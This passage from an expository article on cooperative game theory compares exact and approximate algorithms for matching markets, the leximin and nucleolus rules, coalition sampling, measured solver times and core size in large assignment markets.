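| Duan and colleagues | 1% | (m/ε) log(1/ε) | 6.6 billion |
| Zheng and Henzinger | 1% | m/ε | 1 billion |
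| Zheng and Henzinger | 0.1% | m/ε | 10 billion |

At a billion steps per second, Duan and Su's exact algorithm takes over three minutes, while an approximation with 1% error takes one second. Halving the error doubles the approximation's running time, so Duan and Su's bound is lower for errors below about 0.005%.

The almost-linear exact algorithm of 2022 makes the theoretical case for approximation in two-sided markets much weaker. At ε = 1%, the approximate algorithm's bound is 100m, and the exact algorithm's unknown factor might be larger or smaller than 100. Simplicity, low memory and easy updates are now stronger reasons than speed to approximate in these markets. Weighted general graphs have no comparable exact algorithm. On a general graph of the same size, the exact scaling bound is 400 billion steps, about 60 times Duan and colleagues' bound at ε = 1%.

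### Small errors can change who gets what

A nearly stable allocation can still heavily favor one side. The auction's payoffs of (12, 4, 58, 96) are close to the buyers' corner, (10, 0, 60, 100). With Bertsekas's larger bids, v1 would bid the whole 70 at once because it has no second choice, and the auction would end near the sellers' corner.

One remedy is to run a second auction, in which the sellers bid for buyers, and average the two results to estimate the midpoint between the corners. In the four-player market with e = 4, the second auction gives (66, 60, 4, 40). The average is (39, 32, 31, 68), compared with an exact midpoint of (40, 30, 30, 70). In general, the average leaves no pair short by more than e, although errors in individual payoffs may be larger than e.

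Such errors can build up along a chain of pairs, and a leximin allocation is also vulnerable to them. Suppose sellers u1 to uk trade with buyers v1 to vk, and each trade is worth 100. Each seller except the last could also make a trade worth 100 with the next buyer (u1 with v2, u2 with v3, and so on). Another seller, u0, is not in the best matching but could make a trade worth 90 with v1.

Since u0 gets nothing, v1 must get at least 90, which leaves at most 10 for u1. The edge between u1 and v2 then prevents u2 from getting more than u1, and the same argument applies along the chain. The leximin allocation gives each trading seller 10 and each buyer 90.

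Now suppose the combined payoff of two players who don't trade with each other can fall short of what they could make together by up to e, while each trading pair still divides exactly what it makes. Seller u1 can then get 10 + e, u2 can get 10 + 2e, and uk can get 10 + ke. The leximin rule uses all of this slack to raise the lowest payoffs. If there are 1,000 pairs, the 10 stands for $10,000 and e is $10, the last seller's payoff doubles from $10,000 to $20,000, even though no pair could gain more than $10 by leaving.

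The guarantees for the near-linear algorithms cover the weight of the matching, not leximin or nucleolus payoffs. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, studied more generally what happens when an algorithm solves each leximin round only approximately. For some sets of allocations, the result can be far from leximin however small the error in each round. They proved that this cannot happen in a *convex polytope*, a bounded set with flat sides and finitely many corners, if the error is small enough. The core and the set of excesses that core allocations produce are both convex polytopes, so the theorem covers both leximin and the nucleolus. But it doesn't give a formula, in terms of n or m, for how small the error must be.

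They also analysed a method that avoids rounds by minimizing the sum of exp(−c·x(i)) over all players, where a larger c gives more weight to low payoffs. The two lowest payoffs are never more than about (log n)/c below their leximin values. But the third-lowest and later payoffs can remain far below theirs even for very large c, and even when the possible allocations form a single line segment.

Exact methods for these rules are much slower than an approximate auction. In the market with a million players, the bound is 200 trillion steps for leximin and 30 trillion for the nucleolus, compared with 1 billion for an auction that gives every coalition about 98% of its worth.

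### Approximation can also absorb errors in the weights

The weights are often estimates. Kumabe and Yoshida (2024), in *Lipschitz Continuous Allocations for Optimization Games*, show how much even an exact core allocation can depend on them. Take 101 players in a row, where any two neighbours can make 1 together. The only core allocation gives 1 to each player in an even position and nothing to the others. If the weights of the first and last edges fall to 0, the only core allocation instead gives 1 to each player in an odd position except the two at the ends. A total change of 2 in the weights therefore changes the payoffs by a total of 99.

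Any rule that always selects a core allocation has this problem, including leximin and the nucleolus. Kumabe and Yoshida therefore give up some stability. For any matching game, their polynomial-time algorithm gives every coalition at least 1/2 − ε of its worth, and the total change in payoffs is at most a constant times 1/ε times the total change in weights.

That is a large sacrifice, since two-sided markets always have a core allocation and a two-thirds approximation is possible even when the core is empty. Accepting it makes more sense when the weights are rough guesses or players might misreport them, because a small change in the weights then shifts the total payoffs only slightly.

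### Sampling coalitions

Many other cooperative games have no graph. The only way to learn about such a game may be to query the worth of one coalition at a time, and there are usually too many coalitions to query them all. In 2015, Balcan, Procaccia and Zick applied learning theory to this problem. If an allocation satisfies enough randomly drawn coalitions, it probably satisfies most of the others.

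Yan and Procaccia used this idea in 2021 to approximate the least core. Their method solves the least-core program with only the sampled coalitions' conditions. With n players, at most n of these conditions determine the solution. It also satisfies the rest of the sample, which therefore serves as a test. According to a standard bound for linear programs with random conditions,

2(n + ln(1/δ))/p

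samples are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that at most a fraction p of coalitions are shorter than the least core allows. For 100 players, p = 1% and 99% confidence, that is about 21,000 samples.

Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, avoid the linear program. Their methods start from an equal split and draw small batches of coalitions. If a sampled coalition receives too little, they raise its members' payoffs, then adjust everybody's to keep the total the same. For a fixed permitted shortfall, the expected error after T rounds falls like 1/T^(1/4), so reducing it tenfold can take 10,000 times as many rounds. Another version also searches for the smallest possible shortfall.

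They tested that version on 2,500 random voting games with 100 players, where a coalition is worth 1 if its members have enough votes and 0 otherwise. Given the same computing time, it usually left smaller shortfalls than Yan and Procaccia's method, though not always when a coalition needed about half of the votes. But they estimated the largest shortfall from 50,000 random coalitions, so the true one may be larger.

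Sampling may miss the coalitions most likely to leave. Suppose that 25 separate copies of the four-player market form one game, and each of the 100 players gets 42.5. As in the original market, two pairs in each copy could gain by leaving, which makes 50 pairs in total. But a random coalition has about 50 members, many of whom get more than they could make on their own. Their surplus usually outweighs the pairs' shortfalls, so fewer than two coalitions in a million get less than their worth.

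If we sampled 21,000 coalitions from this game, there would be at least a 97% chance that none received less than its value under the equal split. The methods of Gemp and colleagues start from that split and change payoffs only when a sampled coalition receives less than its value, so they would probably never change it.

Drawing coalitions from a different distribution changes which objections sampling is likely to reveal. If small groups are the most likely to leave, for example, the sample should contain more of them. In a matching game, it is enough to query the worth of every pair, because these worths are the edge weights, and the exact algorithms can then be run on them. With 100 players, there are 4,950 pairs, fewer than a quarter of the 21,000 samples.

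## How large a game can be solved in practice?

Programs for two-sided graphs can match ten million players in about half a minute. For a game without a graph, computing the nucleolus can take eight hours with 30 players. Worst-case bounds correctly predict which of these tasks is harder, but they predict the actual running times poorly.

### Ten million players in a two-sided graph

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *X-Wim*, adapted the Hungarian method to computers with many processor cores. Instead of stopping to change the prices whenever a search runs out of tight edges, X-Wim works like this:

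1. A search may cross edges that are not yet tight, while the program records how far the prices would have to move along each route. All the price changes then happen at once, when the search ends.
2. Many searches start from different unmatched players, and the program uses all the paths they find that do not overlap.
3. The searches start from whichever side has recently produced more usable paths per second.

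These changes help even on a single processor core. Each row of this table adds one of them, and the times are in seconds on random graphs:

| Version | 40,000 players, 1 million edges | 100,000 players, 2.5 million edges |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Hungarian method | 4.56 | 27.80 |
| One price change per search | 2.06 | 12.81 |
| Many paths at once | 1.17 | 5.57 |
| Choice of side | 0.18 | 1.23 |

Fan and colleagues also ran X-Wim on nine graphs from real networks, using a server with 104 processor cores and 512 GB of memory. The largest graph, from YouTube, has 2.27 million vertices and 4.1 million edges. A graph of music recommendations from Yahoo has 273,000 vertices but almost 50 million edges. On one processor core, X-Wim was up to 9.93 times as fast as LEMON, an established C++ library. It was also faster than Google's OR-Tools and the solvers Blossom V and MCFClass on every graph.

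The paper's abstract reports a speedup of up to 56.3 times with eight processor cores, while the main text reports 53.6. Both figures partly reflect the extra hardware, because the other programs use only one core. Going from one core to eight made X-Wim at most 5.4 times faster. Where a real network had no edge weights, Fan and colleagues drew them at random, so results could differ for markets in which most buyers want the same few houses.

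The largest test was a random graph with 10 million vertices and 40 million edges. It took 22 minutes with one thread, 4 minutes with eight and 32 seconds with 96. Across four graphs of similar size, doubling the number of threads made the program 1.70 times as fast on average. Spreading the data in memory evenly across part of the machine had a larger effect than doubling the threads. It cut the time with 48 threads from 55 seconds to 26, which was faster than 96 threads without this change.

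The worst-case bound for X-Wim is O(n²m). For the largest graph, that is 4 × 10²¹ steps, which would take about 127,000 years at a billion steps per second, but the measured time was 22 minutes. LEMON has a much better bound, O(nm log n), which comes to 108 days for this graph, yet it was slower than X-Wim in every comparison.

Whether a program takes advantage of missing edges can matter more than its hardware. HyLAC, a solver for graphics processors, treats missing edges as edges of weight zero. It took 42.3 seconds on the random graph with 40,000 players, about nine times as long as the basic Hungarian method on an ordinary processor.

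### From the matching to the payoffs

X-Wim returns a matching but no core allocation. Internally, it keeps a price for each player, and these prices cover every edge and are tight on the matched ones. But some can be negative, because the program computes a perfect matching, in which every player must be matched. In the four-player market, for example, the prices (100, 60, −30, 40) meet the program's conditions, although v1 would have to pay 30 to take part.

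Fan and colleagues note that adding dummy players turns an ordinary matching problem into a perfect one. One way to do this also produces core payoffs:

1. Make a second copy of the market with the two sides swapped, so that the copies of the sellers join the buyers' side and the copies of the buyers join the sellers' side.
2. Connect each player to their own copy with an edge of weight zero.
3. Find a best perfect matching in the combined graph, and pay each player the average of their two prices.

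The zero-weight edges keep these averages from being negative. The two copies of each original edge ensure that its endpoints together get at least its weight. The best perfect matching is worth twice as much as the original market, so the averages add up to exactly the money available.

This doubles the graph and requires changing the program slightly so that it returns its prices. The earlier shortest-path method needs only the matching. The published times include neither step. Some other software returns the prices directly. For example, the Java library JGraphT has an implementation by Michail that uses exact arithmetic and returns vertex prices as proof that the matching is optimal. Its running time matches Fredman and Tarjan's bound.

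For leximin and leximax, Vazirani gives proofs and running-time bounds but no measured times. On the graph with 10 million vertices, the leximin bound of O(mn log n) comes to 108 days, the same as LEMON's bound. The true time may be far shorter, as it is for matching, but only an experiment could show this. Min-spread is the safer choice at this size. After the matching, it needs only two partial runs of about a billion steps each, so it should be practical wherever the matching is.

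### Thirty players without a graph

In a general game with n players, the input alone is a list of 2ⁿ worths. Benedek, Fliege and Nguyen (2020), in *Finding and verifying the nucleolus of cooperative games*, solved games with up to 30 players on a desktop computer with a 3.3 GHz Intel i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. At eight bytes per worth, the list takes up 8.6 GB for 30 players and would not fit in that computer's memory for 31.

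The algorithm starts from any allocation that gives each player at least what they can make alone. It finds the coalitions with the smallest excess and uses a small linear program to look for a change to the allocation that raises all of these excesses. It then moves the allocation in that direction until another coalition's excess is equally small, and repeats.

To recognize when no such change exists, they improved a test that Elon Kohlberg published in 1971. In the four-player market at (50, 20, 20, 80), the test starts with the two trading pairs, which have the smallest excess, zero. Together they contain every player exactly once, so one pair can gain only if the other loses. The coalitions with the next-smallest excess, 20, include u2 alone, v1 alone and the pair u1–v2. These three also contain every player exactly once, so none can gain unless another loses. Together with the two trading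 pairs, they determine all four payoffs, and the test is complete.

Kohlberg's original test continues until it has covered every coalition. The new version skips coalitions whose payoffs already follow from earlier ones, so it needs at most n − 1 rounds for n players. For one kind of random ten-player game, this reduced the average number of rounds from 964 to 2.3, and the time from 2.5 seconds to 3 milliseconds.

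The table compares average times for the full computation with those of an older method by Derks and Kuipers. In the first kind of game, each coalition of two or more players has a random worth. In the second, only coalitions that leave out at most two players can have a nonzero worth.

| Players | Random worths, new method | Random worths, older method | Large coalitions only, new method | Large coalitions only, older method |
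|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 seconds | 9 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 25 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 30 | 8.2 hours | over 18 hours | 4 minutes | over 18 hours at 29 players |

Three of the four older methods tested ran out of memory or time by the time games reached 25 players. A faster computer would not raise this limit much, because each extra player doubles the number of coalitions.

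The new method fails on some games that a person can solve easily. Benedek and colleagues tried voting games modelled on the United Nations Security Council, with five veto players and any number of players without a veto. In the nucleolus, the veto players share everything equally and the others get nothing. The program ran out of memory at 28 players because an enormous number of coalitions tied for the smallest excess.

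The limit of 30 players does not apply to matching games with a non-empty core. Benedek and colleagues point out that their algorithm runs in polynomial time when given a short list of coalitions that determines the nucleolus. For these games, the single players and edges are enough, so the list for the largest X-Wim graph would have 50 million entries. Their experiments do not cover this case.

Another recent method for general games works only up to about 20 players. *On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) deals with games whose core is empty. In one example, four companies can make 100 together, but the first can make 32 alone and the other three can make 88, so a core allocation would have to pay out at least 120.

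Their remedy is to lower the coalitions' worths until the core is no longer empty, while keeping the sum of the squared reductions as small as possible. The least core, by contrast, allows every coalition the same reduction. Finding the best reductions amounts to choosing the allocation x that minimizes

the sum of max(0, w(S) − x(S))² over all coalitions S.

This formula has only n unknowns, but it sums about a million terms when there are 20 players. The algorithm solves games of that size in a few seconds. An earlier formulation, with one unknown for each coalition, solved games with up to 12 players. The most direct approach needs a list of conditions that nobody has compiled for more than seven players.

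In the simulations, the core of the adjusted game was more likely to contain just one allocation when there were more players. The method therefore usually determines the division without a further fairness rule.

### When the players are countries

International kidney exchange has few players, but finding the worth of each coalition takes a separate matching computation. Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes*, simulated such schemes for what they call, for the first time, a large number of countries. A transplant cannot be split, so a fair division in fractions is usually impossible in any one round. The scheme uses credits to even things out over time:

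1. A fairness rule gives each country an initial share of the transplants available in this round.
2. Credits from earlier rounds raise or lower this share to give a target. For example, a country with a target of 12.4 that gets 12 transplants could carry 0.4 over to the next round.
3. Among the matchings with the most transplants, the program chooses one that makes the largest deviation from a country's target as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on.

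The last step is the leximax comparison, applied to deviations instead of payoffs. It compares only matchings of maximum size, so fairness between countries never reduces the number of transplants in a round.

The simulations use six rules for the initial shares. Two of them, the benefit value and the contribution value, are easy to compute because they depend only on how many transplants each country could achieve alone and how far the total would fall without it. The other four are the nucleolus, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the tau value. The Shapley value is the average number of transplants a country adds when the countries join in random order, and the Banzhaf value is the average number it adds to a random coalition. The tau value is a compromise between the most a country can hope for and the least it can insist on.

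Computing these four rules generally requires the worth of every coalition. With 20 countries, this takes about a million matchings per round, compared with 41 for the easy rules. More patients make each matching slower to compute, but each extra country doubles the number of matchings for these four rules. This is a practical reason to use one of the easy rules in a scheme with many countries.

### Does a large market leave anything to choose?

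In some large markets, the choice of a fairness rule hardly affects anybody's payoff. *The size of the core in assignment markets* (Kanoria, Saban and Sethuraman, 2014) studies markets in which each worker takes one job and each firm offers one. It measures the size of the core as the gap between a worker's highest and lowest core payoffs, averaged over all matched workers.

In this model, every worker can work for every firm, and workers and firms each come in a fixed number of types. A match is worth a fixed amount that depends on the two types, plus the worker's productivity with that type of firm and the firm's productivity with that type of worker. Both productivities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

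Suppose there is only one type on each side and the fixed amount is 10. In every core allocation, each matched firm keeps its own productivity minus a number p that is the same for all firms, and its worker gets the rest. With 5,000 workers and 5,000 firms, p can be anything from about −10 to about 0. Firms get nearly all of the fixed amount when p is near −10, and workers do when p is near 0, so a fairness rule makes a large difference.

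If one firm is added, the least productive firm is left without a worker. Then p must be at least that firm's productivity, or it could hire somebody at a profit, and at most the productivity of the next firm up, which would otherwise lose money. These two bounds differ by only about 0.0002 on average, so there is almost no room to choose p, and the workers get the whole fixed amount.

With several types, the core shrinks more slowly. If ℓ is the number of types on the side that has more of them, Kanoria and colleagues prove that the expected size of the core is at most about

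1/n^(1/ℓ),

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 players, that is 0.0001 for one type, 0.01 for two and 0.16 for five. Getting down to 0.01 with five types would take 10 billion players. No better general bound is possible, because they also construct markets whose cores shrink at this rate.

The theorem assumes that each type makes up at least a fixed share of the market and that no group of worker types has exactly as many members as any group of firm types. The second condition rules out balanced markets like the one with 5,000 on each side.

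A larger imbalance between the numbers of firms and workers makes the core smaller. With 10,000 players, five types of worker and one type of firm, the bound on the core's size is 0.16 if there is one more firm than workers, and 0.0006 if there are 1,000 more.

Romm and Hassidim (2014), in *An Approximate Law of One Price in Random Assignment Games*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model, where each worker–firm pair has its own bounded random element. Workers with about the same skills get roughly equal wages in any given core allocation, but in a balanced market the general level of wages can still vary a lot from one core allocation to another. According to a later version, *An approximate law of one price in random assignment markets*, even a slight imbalance makes the core allocations converge.

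*Convergence of the Core in Assignment Markets* (Kanoria, Saban and Sethuraman, 2018) concludes that online matching platforms have little power to redistribute welfare unless they change the rules of the market. If so, choosing a fair core allocation can do little to help the weaker side. A small core can also be very unequal, as in the shoe market.

The choice of core allocation can still matter in a large game, however. In Kanoria and colleagues' model, every worker can compete for every firm, but many real markets are local. If a game consists of a million copies of the four-player market, v1 in each copy can still get anything from 0 to 60. Having many small types has a similar effect, and Kanoria and colleagues suspect that the core could also be larger if productivities had no upper limit.

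A market's organizers can tell which case applies by computing the sellers' corner and the buyers' corner from a single best matching and comparing them. If the corners differ by only a few dollars for each player, each player's payoff at the midpoint is within half that difference of their payoff in any other core allocation, so a slower fairness rule is not worth running.
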